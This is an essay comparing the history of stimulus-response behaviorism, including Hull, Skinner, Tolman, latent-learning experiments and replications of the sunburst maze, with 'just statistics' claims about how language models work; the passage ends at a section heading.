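# Behaviorism's fall as a precedent for "just statistics" accounts of language models

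## Stimulus-response psychology and the claim that language models are just statistics

Behaviorism was a movement in psychology that tried to explain what animals and people do from observable events, without relying on people's reports of what they think or feel. It was prominent in the United States from about 1900 to 1970. Its best-known theories explained behavior by learned links between stimuli, such as a tone or the sight of a corridor, and responses, such as pressing a bar or turning left. In the mid-twentieth century, critics argued that these explanations failed when an animal or a speaker did something new.

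A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. People who doubt that such programs reason or understand often call them "just statistics", meaning that their abilities are only statistical association among words. This debate reuses some of the vocabulary of the dispute over behaviorism. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a language model would have to memorize "infinitely many stimulus-response pairs" to respond coherently to unfamiliar inputs. The philosopher Yetman (2025) takes this remark as a starting point in *Representation in large language models*. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, also borrow a method from the study of animal minds. For more than a century, researchers in that field have tried a deflationary explanation first, such as a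 reflex or simple conditioning, and then looked for evidence that refutes it. Millière and Buckner propose doing the same for language models, with retrieval from memory as the deflationary explanation to test first.

### Connections and reinforcement

In the 1930s, the psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry rats in a box with a small bar on one wall. Before any training, a rat will press the bar occasionally, perhaps one to ten times an hour. Skinner then connected the bar to a food dispenser, so that each press delivered a pellet. One unusually slow rat first pressed the bar after five minutes, then took 51½, 47½ and 25 minutes to make its second, third and fourth presses. After the fourth pellet, the gaps shrank to 43 seconds, then 21, and soon to 10 or 15. Most of his rats learned sooner, and about a quarter pressed at full speed after a single pellet.

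A stimulus-response connection is a learned link that makes a response more likely when a given stimulus is present. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) gives the example of a hungry rat that hears a tone, presses a lever and gets food. The food is a reinforcement, an event that strengthens the behavior it follows. According to Clark Hull, the leading stimulus-response theorist, eating strengthens the link between tone and press because it reduces the rat's hunger. After many repetitions, the tone can set off the press automatically, even when the rat is barely hungry.

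Food strengthened the link from the tone to the press but is not part of it. A rat with only this link presses because the tone sounded, not because it expects a pellet. The theory explains a whole route through a maze by adding more links of the same sort, with the sights and textures at each corner triggering the correct turn. Hull and his colleagues assumed that connections studied in very simple settings would later explain behavior in its full complexity. In the memoir *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, Sharp (2024), a neuroscientist who trained in Hull's tradition, describes that assumption as an article of faith.

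### Hull, Skinner and Tolman

The behaviorists Hull, Skinner and Edward Tolman disagreed sharply about what a psychologist may say about an animal's internal workings, so an argument against one of their theories may not apply to another.

Hull, who worked at Yale, was happy to posit internal variables provided that he could tie each one to observable events. His list included habit strength (the strength of the stimulus-response connection), drive (hunger, for instance) and incentive. The tendency to perform a response depended on habit strength and drive together, so a well-trained rat that had just eaten might do nothing. The aim, as Sharp describes it, was to calculate the exact probability of each response on each trial. One equation that Hull and others used for the growth of an association was

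ΔV = β(λ − V)

where V is the present strength of the association, λ is the most that the reinforcement can support, β is a learning rate and ΔV is the gain on one trial. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, an association that starts at zero reaches 0.2 after one trial, 0.36 after two and about 0.49 after three, so the early trials do most of the work. Purpose and expectation had no place among Hull's basic terms. To avoid smuggling them in, he advised psychologists to think of the animal as "a completely self-maintaining robot", made of materials as unlike themselves as possible.

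Skinner thought that even variables like Hull's did more harm than good. *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (Skinner, 1950) objects to explaining behavior by something at another level, whether events in the nervous system, mental events, or a "conceptual" system that nobody observes directly. Skinner did not deny that such events might occur or that other sciences might study them, but he thought that appealing to them postponed the work of explaining behavior. If a psychologist says that an animal acts as it does because it expects food, the psychologist then has to explain the expectation, which is at least as hard as explaining the behavior. Skinner defined learning as a change in the probability of a response, and his basic measurement was the rate of responding.

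One of Skinner's classroom demonstrations shows what he could do by measuring only the rate of response. Nine pigeons had learned to peck at a yellow triangle for occasional food, and in half an hour they averaged more than 1,100 pecks each. Skinner then replaced the yellow triangle with a red one and stopped the food, and pecking dropped sharply. When he brought back the yellow triangle, still without food, the birds immediately resumed rapid pecking, then slowed as birds usually do when food no longer comes. Skinner called this stimulus control, meaning that a stimulus makes a particular response more probable. This description uses only the triangle's color, the history of feeding and a count of pecks, and doesn't specify what happens inside the bird.

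Tolman, at Berkeley, was the leading opponent of stimulus-response theory, though he called himself a behaviorist. According to his theory, purposive behaviorism, an animal learns how the things around it are related and uses this knowledge to pursue a goal. In a 1948 article, he argued that the brain is more like a map control room than a telephone exchange, which merely connects incoming calls to outgoing lines. His term "cognitive map" now means an internal record of how places or states relate, which an animal can use to follow routes it has never practiced.

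A plus-shaped maze shows the difference between him and Hull. Suppose a rat always starts from the north arm and finds food in the west arm, which means turning right at the center. If it then starts from the south arm, it will go east if it has learned to turn right, or west if it has learned where the food is. Rats can do either, and Goodman reports that the outcome depends on factors such as the amount of training and what the animal can see around the maze.

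Most historians and psychologists treat Tolman's 1948 article as his break with behaviorism. Delmore (2024), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that he made no such break. Tolman hardly mentioned the maps again, and in 1959 he still described his beliefs, expectancies and representations as "merely an aid to thinking", a private logic for predicting behavior from what the experimenter does. On this reading, the maps were a metaphor in a quarrel among behaviorists, chiefly over whether psychology should imitate physiology. One sentence in the 1948 article counts against this reading, since Tolman wrote that something like a map "gets established in the rat's brain". But his 1959 statement is explicit, and it puts him closer to Hull than the usual account does. The encyclopedia entry *Hull, Clark L* credits Tolman with describing the place in behavior theory of intervening variables,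 the internal quantities that stand between stimulus and response. Both men used such variables but disagreed about which ones an explanation needs.

### How developers train a language model

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The older kind of language model, the n-gram model, uses only counts of how often each word followed the few words before it in a body of text. If "on the" occurs 60 times in the text and "mat" comes next 3 times, a simple n-gram model gives "mat" a probability of 3 in 60 after "on the", whatever came earlier in the sentence.

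Current language models are neural networks. They turn tokens into lists of numbers and put these through a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. The results depend on the network's weights, which are billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. A mechanism called self-attention lets each token draw on earlier ones, near or far, so the processing of "it" can depend on the noun the pronoun stands for.

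Training starts from random weights. The training program takes a stretch of text, say "The cat is on the mat", and has the network compute a probability for every token (a word or word piece) that could follow "The cat is on the". Suppose "mat" gets 0.1. The program scores the error as the negative logarithm of that number, about 2.3; a probability of 0.5 would have scored about 0.7. It then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this step an enormous number of times with other stretches of text. This method is called next-token prediction. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

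A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with another question, so developers train it further with feedback on its answers. The model produces several answers to a request, which are graded by a person who compares them, a second model trained on such comparisons, or a program that checks whether code runs or a sum is correct. The training program then adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less probable. Engineers call this reinforcement learning, a term that goes back to the psychology of learning. The process does resemble training the rat to press the bar, because in both cases what follows a behavior makes similar behavior more likely.

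Both training stages change the same weights, and neither creates a separate store of rules or rewards. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and mainly the input text varies from one reply to the next.

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner modified the equation above so that all the stimuli present on a trial share a single prediction error, the gap between what they jointly predict and what happens. Sharp points out that core ideas of their model also appear in the learning rules of neural networks. But a weight in a language model usually links one internal number to another rather than one word to another, so it is not a stimulus-response connection. Any single next-token prediction also depends on a very large number of weights at once. Knowing that training works by small corrections of error is therefore not enough to tell us what kind of process it builds.

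### Four claims that "just statistics" can make

"Just statistics" can mean that the model stores word counts, which is true of an n-gram model but false of a neural network, whose weights are not tallies. More loosely, it can mean that the weights amount to a look-up table, a list that pairs inputs with outputs, and that the model retrieves its answers without working them out. This version is harder to dismiss because, as Millière and Buckner point out, neural networks can memorize the answers to millions of examples that researchers have labeled at random, where there is no rule to find. Yetman explains how to test for a look-up table using new inputs. A multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, but a procedure for multiplying can still give the answer. He concludes from such tests that language models do not always rely on look-up tables. Millière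 and Buckner likewise hold that models can produce new combinations as well as repeat long passages of their training text.

People also say that a language model was "only trained to predict text". This is true of a model trained only on next-token prediction, but not of the chat assistants that developers have trained further on feedback. Even when the claim is true, it doesn't specify the mechanism. A student whose only aim is to pass an exam may memorize the answer key or learn the subject. Yetman finds this ambiguity between task and mechanism in a much-quoted 2021 description by Bender and colleagues, which calls a language model a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. This is trivially true if it describes the task, which is to produce tokens in line with how tokens combine in a body of text. If it describes the algorithm,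 it means that the model draws at random from a stored table, which could well be false.

A further claim is that the model's steps are associations, not inferences. An association leads from one item to another because the two have appeared together before, as "Paris" leads to "France". An inference leads to a conclusion because of the structure of the premises, so it also works for premises that nobody has combined before. "Every glorp is a fendle" and "Max is a glorp" imply that Max is a fendle, even though no text has linked Max with fendles.

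The line is sometimes less clear. Some skeptics hold that language models retrieve approximately, by similarity, and Yetman invents a toy translator to show how that could work. It files English words under French ones by pairs of letters, so that "kitten" goes under *chaton*. When given "kitty", which it has not stored, it correctly returns *chaton* because "kitten" is the closest match, sharing the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt". A defender of the association claim can count this as a success. Yetman replies that a system which sorts new inputs by stored features already has internal representations of those features, so the skeptic has described one way for representation to work, not an alternative to it. He seems right about this example, but it doesn't follow that the translator infers anything, and "association" now covers much more than a link between two words.

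This sense of "just statistics" is the closest to Hull, because it names a kind of internal process and asserts that nothing else is at work. Skinner would have had little use for it, because he wanted to do without statements about internal processes, such as what happens between a prompt and an answer. He would have asked about the training and the resulting probabilities instead.

The last claim is that the model's words refer to nothing. The usual argument is that the model has processed only text, never the things the text is about, so "Toronto" in its output does not refer to the city. An argument on the other side goes back to the 1950s, when the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. Millière and Buckner trace the ancestry of language models to this idea. Programs that learn a list of numbers for each word from its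 contexts alone recover some relations of meaning. For example, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". This is evidence that patterns of use carry information about how meanings are related, but it does not show that any word in the system refers to a king. Yetman, who argues that language models have internal representations, stays neutral on whether these represent only features of text or features of the world.

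Claims about how a language model was trained, whether it reasons, and whether its words mean anything can be true or false separately. A railway station's announcement system may only play stored sentences from a table, yet "the 9:15 is late" refers to a train. A program that checks proofs in formal logic applies rules of inference to symbols that need not refer to anything. A model trained only to predict text might make inferences, and a model with extensive feedback training might still work by association. So an argument from "its developers trained it to predict text" to "it cannot reason", or to "its words mean nothing", needs a further premise, and people usually disagree about that premise.

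### Three complaints against behaviorism

Stimulus-response theory and the association claim about language models are appealing partly because both look economical. An explanation can be economical in two ways. Its mechanism is simple if it posits only a few basic kinds of internal process, as when an animal runs on stimulus-response connections alone. The explanation is short if someone can derive the behavior from a brief statement, which must include every separate association the explanation relies on. A multiplication table up to 12 × 12 involves only one kind of step, retrieval, but stating it in full takes 144 entries.

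Critics of behaviorism made three complaints. The first was that stimulus-response theorists kept their theory by adding machinery to it. When rats turned out to have learned the layout of a maze before they had any reward for doing so, the theorists posited further responses inside the animal. The second was that if each new piece of behavior needs its own connection, the explanation grows with the behavior and never extends beyond it. Bender and Koller raised the same difficulty for language models with their point about infinitely many pairs. The third was that the theory's terms could be empty. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in a 1959 review of Skinner's book on language that "stimulus" and "response" have a definite meaning in the laboratory, but that when Skinner applied them to conversation, his claims became either false or empty. Stimulus-response theorists made a similar complaint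 about their critics. By Sharp's account, the evidence that rats had cognitive maps was their flexible behavior, and when anyone asked what a cognitive map was, the answer seemed to be whatever made flexible behavior possible.

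## Latent learning in rats and how stimulus-response theory was extended to explain it

The charge that stimulus-response theorists saved their theory by adding mechanisms to it rests largely on experiments in which rats seemed to learn a maze without a reward. Hugh Blodgett, working at Berkeley, where Tolman taught, published the first of these in 1929. His maze had six units, each with a choice between an alley that led onward and a dead end. Doors closed behind the rat so it could not return to an earlier unit. Hungry rats ran the maze once a day, and Blodgett counted how often they entered a dead end.

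In Blodgett's maze experiment, one group of rats found food at the end of the maze from day 1, another from day 3 and another from day 7. Until then, the two later groups ate only in their cages, some time after the run, and their errors fell very little. Once they had eaten in the maze, their errors dropped sharply, and within a day or two they ran about as well as the rats that had found food from the start. Blodgett called this latent learning, which means learning that does not show in behavior until there is a reason to use it. Researchers now also apply the term to language models.

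In a plain stimulus-response theory, only reinforcement such as food strengthens a connection, so six runs without food should have taught the rats nothing. The group that first ate in the maze on day 7 should have performed on day 8 as the other rats did on day 2, the day after their own first meal there.

Some stimulus-response theorists did not think that learning needed reinforcement. Edwin Guthrie held that a response becomes linked to a stimulus simply by occurring in its presence. Philip Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, points out that this theory errs in the opposite direction, by underestimating the effect of food. Doors in the maze made every rat leave each unit by the correct alley, so on Guthrie's theory the rats should have done equally well with or without food, but food made a large difference.

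Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with larger groups and a 14-unit maze. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found it from day 11 onward. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, the third group made about as few errors as the first, which had eaten there 11 times. The educational psychologist Ormrod (2008) notes that the third group later did better than the first, and that the rats that never found food also improved somewhat.

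Hull's equation for the growth of an association, ΔV = β(λ − V), shows how badly the plain theory fits. Suppose λ is 1 when the rat finds food and 0 when it does not, and β is 0.2. After ten runs without food, the connection for each correct turn still has strength 0, and one meal raises it to 0.2. In rats that have eaten in the maze 11 times, it is 0.91. The two groups should therefore have performed very differently on day 12.

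Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt ran a different kind of test at the University of Iowa and reported it briefly in 1940. Although Spence was Hull's closest ally, Tolman thought this was probably the best demonstration of latent learning so far. The maze was a simple Y, with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. Before each session, the rats ate and drank as much as they wanted. They still ran, because the experimenters moved them to a cage with other rats after each run. Over seven days, each rat made 14 runs to each side. Spence and Lippitt then made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first test run, most of the hungry rats went left and most of the thirsty rats went right.

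A plain stimulus-response theory predicts an even split, because each rat had practiced both turns equally and found the same reward, the company of other rats, on both sides. Hunger might make a rat run faster, but it would strengthen the tendencies to turn left and right by the same amount.

### Habit, drive and incentive

Hull's theory already had variables besides habit strength, as Ormrod notes, and he changed the role of one of them to explain latent learning. In his 1943 book, a larger reward built a stronger habit. In his 1952 book, the size of the reward determined a separate quantity, incentive, which could rise or fall quickly, and no longer affected the habit.

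His explanation of Blodgett's result then went as follows. Rats that found no food still got a mild reward at the end of each run, because the experimenter took them out of the maze. Even a mild reward was enough for habit strength to grow from run to run. But the rats had little incentive to use the habit until they found food. The formula for performance was

E = H × D × K

where E is the strength of the tendency to respond, H is habit strength, D is drive (here, hunger) and K is incentive. Take a rat with H = 0.6 and D = 1. While there is no food, K might be 0.1, so E is 0.06. One meal in the maze raises K to 1, and E rises to 0.6. The tendency is ten times as strong the next day, although the habit has hardly changed.

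This explains why the rat would run harder, but Blodgett counted errors. To explain fewer errors, Hull also needed the habit of taking the correct alley to be stronger than the habit of entering the blind. According to his goal gradient principle, a run strengthens a turn less when the path from that turn to the goal is longer. Entering a blind lengthens the path because the rat has to make a detour before it reaches the end of the maze. In *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning*, Hull (1934) worked out an example for a maze in which one path was nearly four times as long as the other. Each run by the short path added 4.28 units of strength, and each run by the long path added 0.96.

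Suppose H is 0.6 for the correct turn and 0.4 for the turn into the blind. With K at 0.1, the two tendencies are 0.06 and 0.04. Hull also assumed that the strength of a tendency varies from moment to moment. If each one varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the rat turns correctly about 56 percent of the time and makes about six errors in 14 choices. When K rises to 1, the tendencies become 0.6 and 0.4. The same variation now matters much less, so the rat turns correctly about 92 percent of the time and makes about one error in 14 choices.

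These numbers are invented, but they show that a gradual change in habits can produce a sudden change in errors. The formula also fits the slight improvement of rats that never found food, because their habits were growing and K was small but not zero. It explains why Tolman and Honzik's late group caught up after one meal, since both groups had made the same number of runs and now had the same incentive, but it does not explain why the late group then did better.

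The size of this change depends heavily on multiplying drive by incentive. Spence later preferred to add them before multiplying by habit, so that E = H × (D + K). With the same numbers, D + K rises from 1.1 to 2, and the gap between the two tendencies less than doubles instead of growing tenfold. This version produces a sudden fall in errors only if incentive after a meal is much larger than drive.

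Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale proposed another explanation of the same general kind, which Philip Jensen considered the reinforcement theorists' best. They suggested that once a rat has found food in the goal box, the sights and smells of the maze arouse a drive for food, which adds to the rat's ordinary hunger on the next run. This extra drive multiplies a small existing difference in habit. On this account, errors should fall suddenly only if the rat has not previously found food in that maze or a very similar one.

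### The anticipatory goal response

The formula does not explain how food at the end of the maze can affect what a rat does at the beginning, where it has never eaten. Hull's answer was the anticipatory goal response, a small part of the eating response that occurs before the rat reaches the food. *Clark Hull*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, describes how this was supposed to work. A rat that eats in the goal box salivates and chews, and what it sees and feels there becomes linked to these responses. After several runs, some of the responses begin before the rat reaches the food. It cannot swallow food it does not have, but it can salivate and chew slightly in the alley.

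Chewing also produces sensations in the muscles and tendons. In Hull's theory, these sensations are stimuli like any others, so they can become linked to the next running movement. This movement brings the rat to the next part of the maze, where the surroundings set off a little more chewing, and the cycle repeats. Hull could therefore explain using only stimuli and responses why a rat behaves as if it expects food around the corner. UTEP calls the result a "wildly complex explanation for what seems like a simple sequence of behaviors".

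According to *Hull, Clark L*, Hull accepted that animals have knowledge and purposes, but thought that more basic stimulus-response events explained them. Spence then used the anticipatory goal response to explain incentive. According to a chapter outline from McGraw Hill, he proposed that this response produces an internal stimulus that increases motivation much as a drive does, so incentive is high wherever the surroundings evoke a strong anticipatory response. Spence had another reason to revise Hull's theory after James Olds and Peter Milner found in 1954 that electrical stimulation of the brain could act as a reward. This was hard to reconcile with Hull's view that a reward works by reducing a drive.

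The explanation has to be more elaborate for Spence and Lippitt's rats, which were neither hungry nor thirsty during training and so had no reason to eat or drink in the maze. A stimulus-response theorist can reply that a rat has eaten similar food all its life, so merely seeing it sets off slight chewing, and seeing water sets off slight lapping. The chewing becomes linked to the sights of the left arm and the lapping to those of the right.

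If eating and drinking shared a single anticipatory response, both arms would evoke it equally and a hungry rat would have no reason to go left. The theorist therefore needs one response for food, such as chewing, and another for water, such as lapping. Hunger must strengthen chewing more than lapping, and thirst must do the opposite. A hungry rat then has more incentive to go left, and a thirsty rat has more incentive to go right.

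J. A. Deutsch argued in 1956 that several of Hull's derivations do not follow from his premises, including those for latent learning and for reasoning, in which a rat combines things it has learned separately. Such a derivation could fail, for example, when the hungry rat reaches the fork in the Y-maze. During training, the rat went from the fork to food 14 times and to water 14 times, so the sight of the fork might set off both chewing and lapping, with hunger making the chewing stronger. But if the rat had chewed at the fork in training, it would have turned left and right equally often afterward. The sensations of chewing would then be linked equally strongly to both turns, and the theory would again predict an even split.

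One can fix this by assuming that the rat looks down each arm before it moves and approaches whichever arm evokes more chewing. Rats do often look back and forth at a choice point. But this adds an assumption, and a rat that checks each arm and takes the one with the stronger anticipatory response is doing something close to what Tolman meant by acting on an expectation.

### Were the additions justified?

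Adding an assumption to save a theory is reasonable if independent evidence supports the assumption, or if the assumption leads to new predictions that might be false.

Hull also had good evidence, independent of Blodgett's experiment, for separating incentive from habit. In 1942, Leo Crespi measured how fast rats ran down a straight alley for different amounts of food. When he increased the amount, the rats sped up within a few trials, and when he reduced it, they slowed down just as abruptly. This is hard to explain if reward size affects only a habit that grows in small steps.

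In 1934, Hull also used the anticipatory goal response to explain how rats become oriented in a maze, and he derived some surprising predictions from it. Once a rat has begun to anticipate the food, it should prefer blind alleys that point toward the goal, because they resemble the start of a short route there. Practice should then temporarily worsen its performance, as it enters these alleys more often during an early part of training. Later, the frustration of reaching the dead end should weaken the tendency to go forward, and the rat should turn back a little earlier each time until it no longer enters. Long alleys pointing toward the food should therefore be harder to unlearn than short ones, and a faint buzzer might make a trained rat enter one again.

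The claim that the rat expects food does not by itself lead to these predictions, but Hull needed several other assumptions to derive them. He introduced the effect of frustration as "a supplementary hypothesis", and he chose the strengths of the competing tendencies for the sake of the example. His theory could be wrong in many specific ways, but it had so many adjustable parts that it was often unclear which of them a failed prediction would count against.

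The anticipatory responses were also difficult to find. An observer can easily miss a few drops of saliva or a slight movement of the jaw, so a theorist could assume they had occurred whenever the explanation needed them. In 1962, Walter Kintsch and R. S. Witte tested the idea more directly by recording saliva while dogs pressed a bar for food. The dogs tended to begin pressing before they began to salivate, so salivation came too late to help cause the pressing. Spence's supporters could still say that the relevant response was some other part of eating, or an event inside the nervous system, but they would then be giving up the observable movement that had made the idea attractive.

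The weakest part of Hull's reply was its appeal to a mild reward. Every maze run ends, and the rat usually leaves for somewhere more comfortable. If a theorist can count any such change as reinforcement after seeing that the rat has learned, no experiment can show learning without reinforcement. Sharp recalls a similar confidence among stimulus-response theorists, who could insist that any seemingly insightful behavior might prove fully predictable in the right theoretical framework.

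An experiment by Philip Jensen made it harder to explain latent learning by treating removal from the maze as the reward. He let one group of rats explore a six-unit maze without food for three hours on each of two days, while a control group stayed in a smaller maze. He lifted each rat out from wherever it was at the end of the session, so removal could not have consistently rewarded the correct path. He then put food in the six-unit maze and gave both groups 16 test runs. The rats that had explored it did better. The experiment used only 21 rats, but the result agreed with earlier studies of free exploration.

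I would not group these additions together as rescue devices, since the evidence for them differs so much.

Adding incentive was a fair extension of the theory. The separate responses for food and water were plausible but hard to observe, and assuming a mild reward came close to making the theory unfalsifiable.

The changes also brought the two sides closer together. According to Ormrod, Tolman had proposed that reinforcement affects performance rather than learning. Once Hull had reward size affect incentive instead of habit strength, he agreed with much of this, but he still held that learning requires some reward, however small. Spence eventually dropped even that requirement for habits like running a maze, proposing that they strengthen with practice alone. But he still thought the rat had learned a set of habits, while Tolman thought it had learned the maze's layout.

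### What Tolman's theory predicted

Tolman's explanation of Blodgett's result is shorter. As the rat runs the maze, it learns what leads to what, and once it has found food, it uses this knowledge to reach the food with as little effort as possible. But knowing where food is does not by itself make a rat move, and Guthrie complained in 1935 that Tolman left the rat "buried in thought".

Two years later, Guthrie made the objection more specific. He wrote that Tolman had to introduce a new principle to get from an expectation to an actual movement. Guthrie accepted the word "expectation" as long as it did not imply language, but he thought a "set to eat" was just some saliva and chewing movements left over from earlier meals. In Tolman's account of the maze, the extra principle is the rule about least effort. Without that rule, a rat with a perfect map might sit still. Adding it still does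 not let the theory predict how many errors the rat will make after one meal.

In a 1954 review of Tolman's theory, MacCorquodale and Meehl questioned whether anyone could deduce the latent learning results from it, and so whether the experiments tested it at all. The objection was serious because psychologists generally regarded these experiments as the most important evidence for the theory. Lambert (1956), in *A Logical Analysis of Tolman's Theory of Learning*, tried to answer it by rewriting the theory in formal logic. He took notions such as demand, expectation and response tendency as basic, stated postulates that connect them, and derived at least some versions of latent learning as theorems. The deduction was therefore possible, but Lambert first had to supply much that Tolman had left informal, so Tolman's theory needed additions, as stimulus-response theory did.

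There was also evidence that rats might learn less than a map. In two further experiments, Philip Jensen changed what the rats could explore. When he blocked off the blind alleys, leaving only the correct path, exploration gave the rats no advantage in the later test. It also didn't help when he opened up the whole maze, leaving no blind alleys and many routes to the food. A rat with a map of the open maze should have reached the food more efficiently than a newcomer.

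He concluded that the rats in his first experiment had mainly learned to avoid dead ends. After a rat had been confined in a dead end, the sights there no longer attracted it, so it already tended to take the correct path before there was any food. This explains all three of his results without a map or a reward. But his groups were small, so his failure to find a difference between them is weak evidence that there is none. The explanation also depends on the maze having dead ends, so it would need some addition to cover the choice between food and water in the Y-maze.

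### The reviews of the 1950s and the textbooks since

In a 1951 review of latent learning that listed 76 references, Donald Thistlethwaite distinguished four experimental designs. In the first, rats made a series of runs before food appeared, as in Blodgett's experiment. In the second, they explored freely. In the third, they were sated during training, as in Spence and Lippitt's Y-maze. In the fourth, they had a need that the object in the maze did not satisfy, such as thirst when there was food.

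Thistlethwaite sided with Tolman, but the findings were uneven. Philip Jensen reports that rats usually benefited from earlier runs or exploration, while the results with sated rats and irrelevant needs were "highly contradictory". Spence and Lippitt published a negative result in 1946. They trained thirsty rats in a Y-maze with water on one side and food on the other, then made them hungry. The rats kept going to the side where they had found water, as a theory of habits would predict.

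Blodgett's design also has a weakness that using more rats would not fix. By the time the groups are compared, rats that have found food since day 1 may differ from the late groups in hunger and experience of the maze as well as in reward. It is difficult to construct a control group that differs from the late groups only in lacking the unrewarded runs. Philip Jensen therefore preferred free exploration, where the control rats can spend the same time exploring somewhere else.

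Students learned little of this uncertainty from their textbooks. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (2006), Robert Jensen reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004 and found several persistent errors. These included the claims that the experiments proved beyond doubt that learning does not need reinforcement, that behavioral theories could not account for the results, and that a cognitive map is the only explanation.

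Similar simplifications appear in current teaching material. Lumen Learning's *Other Types of Learning* describes Tolman and Honzik's late group as racing through the maze on day 11. But the rats ran once a day and first found food at the end of that day's run, so the sudden improvement came on day 12. The text also claims that if reinforcement were necessary for learning, these rats should have remained as slow as those that never found food. But a reinforcement theorist would have expected them to start improving gradually once they found it. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* dates the improvement correctly but attributes it to learning by rats that "had never received reinforcements". The two sides disagreed precisely about whether removal from the maze counts as a reinforcement.

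Robert Jensen is right that the experiments did not rule out every behavioral explanation, although Deutsch's objections make it doubtful that Hull's derivations succeeded. In *Edward Chace Tolman*, Ritchie (1964) makes the more modest claim that his former collaborator's experiments exposed "ambiguities and confusions" in the belief that learning requires rewards. This fits the evidence better than the textbook version, since the experiments forced Hull to separate a reward's effect on learning from its effect on performance. Tolman also had other evidence for cognitive maps, including experiments on shortcuts, that did not depend on whether the rats had a reward.

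The textbooks also tended to present Skinner as a stimulus-response theorist who thought learning requires reinforcement, which Robert Jensen considers another error. Skinner rejected theories like Hull's, so a failure in Hull's derivations is not necessarily a failure in Skinner's approach.

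## What later experiments did to the evidence for cognitive maps

Tolman's best-known evidence for cognitive maps came from an experiment on shortcuts. In 1946 he, Ritchie and Donald Kalish trained 56 female rats to cross a round table, enter an alley on the far side and follow it left, right and right again to a long final stretch with food at the end. A desk lamp behind the food was the only light in the room. After five complete runs, the experimenters took away the food box, blocked the alley and set up 18 new paths that fanned out from the table, an arrangement known as the sunburst maze. Path 6 led almost exactly to where the food had been. Three rats never chose a path, and 19 of the other 53, or 36 percent, took path 6. Tolman's group counted choices among only 12 of the paths, so random choice would have sent about 8 percent of the rats down each.

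No rat had ever run along path 6, so food could not have strengthened a connection to it. Tolman used the result in his 1948 article on cognitive maps, which has more than 4,000 citations. Textbooks adopted the result as the classic demonstration that rats have maps.

### Repeating the shortcut experiment

Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, collected every published version of the experiment they could find. They found 13 studies, including the original, with 47 experiments on rats, squirrel monkeys and people. The subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 percent of the experiments. In 32 percent they preferred the paths right beside the blocked one, and in 26 percent they had no preference. In the rest they favored the outermost paths, paths that led toward or away from a light, or paths with nothing special about them. None of the six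 studies from the first 20 years after the original found a preference for the shortcut.

If anything, this tally overstates the support for Tolman. Duvelle and Grieves counted a result as a shortcut when the shortcut tied with another kind of path, and researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect. Few psychologists seem to have noticed the failures. Half of the 12 replications had fewer than ten citations by May 2025.

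The preference for neighboring paths seems to fit stimulus-response theory. A rat that has learned to head north from the table finds the way blocked and does the nearest thing to what it did before. In one circular version of the maze, a path led straight to the food's location and the lamp, but most rats chose paths beside the blocked one, even though these led in the opposite direction. However, untrained rats also tend to choose these paths, perhaps because a wall or a shadow there offers shelter, so the maze's construction probably explains part of the preference.

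The original experiment had several flaws. The room was too small for the six leftmost paths to be full length, so when a rat ran down one of them, Tolman's group ignored that choice and counted the rat's next one. All six led away from the food, so this rule may have inflated the shortcut's share. The rats were also unusual, because they came from strains bred for good or bad maze running and had just spent 18 days learning a different maze. They took an average of three and a half minutes to commit to a path, and every one of them tried the blocked alley first. Tolman's group also did not report where the rats' home cages stood. A year later, Ritchie found that rats in the same laboratory were using their home cages to orient themselves, and that their performance changed drastically when he removed the cages.

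The most common objection is that the rats could simply have run toward the lamp. When later experimenters moved the lamp, rats followed it no more often than chance would predict. This weakens the objection, but Tolman never separated the lamp from the food, so nobody can rule it out for his rats. Duvelle and Grieves found no single flaw that explains the original result. Even experimenters who closely copied the apparatus and training did not reproduce it.

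These failures don't show that rats lack maps. A rat that finds the alley blocked and the food box gone may start exploring, or may be too frightened to go anywhere. In one close copy of the experiment, more than half the rats chose no path. Duvelle and Grieves therefore reject the sunburst maze as a test, but they think other behavioral experiments and recordings of brain cells provide good evidence for cognitive maps.

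Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, built the maze in virtual reality and had 60 people walk the indirect route seven times to find a picture of a packet of crisps. For 20 of them, a light hung near the goal during both training and test. Their median choice fell between paths 6 and 7, and four of them took path 6. Another 20 never saw a light, and for the last 20 the light moved to the other side of the maze before the test. In both groups the median choice was path 9, next to the blocked corridor.

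Wilson and Wilson then returned everyone to the training maze and asked them to point to the goal. The average error was between 26 and 33 degrees in every group, compared with 90 degrees for random pointing. Most people could also draw a fairly accurate plan. So even the people without a guiding light had a reasonable idea of where the goal was, yet most of them had not taken the direct path. How well people drew the plan was almost unrelated to which path they chose or how well they pointed. Wilson and Wilson suggest that people worked out the plan only when asked for it. High walls also hid where each corridor led, so a person with a good map might still have distrusted the shortcut. Either way, the choice of path is a poor measure of what someone has learned about the layout.

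### Place learning and response learning

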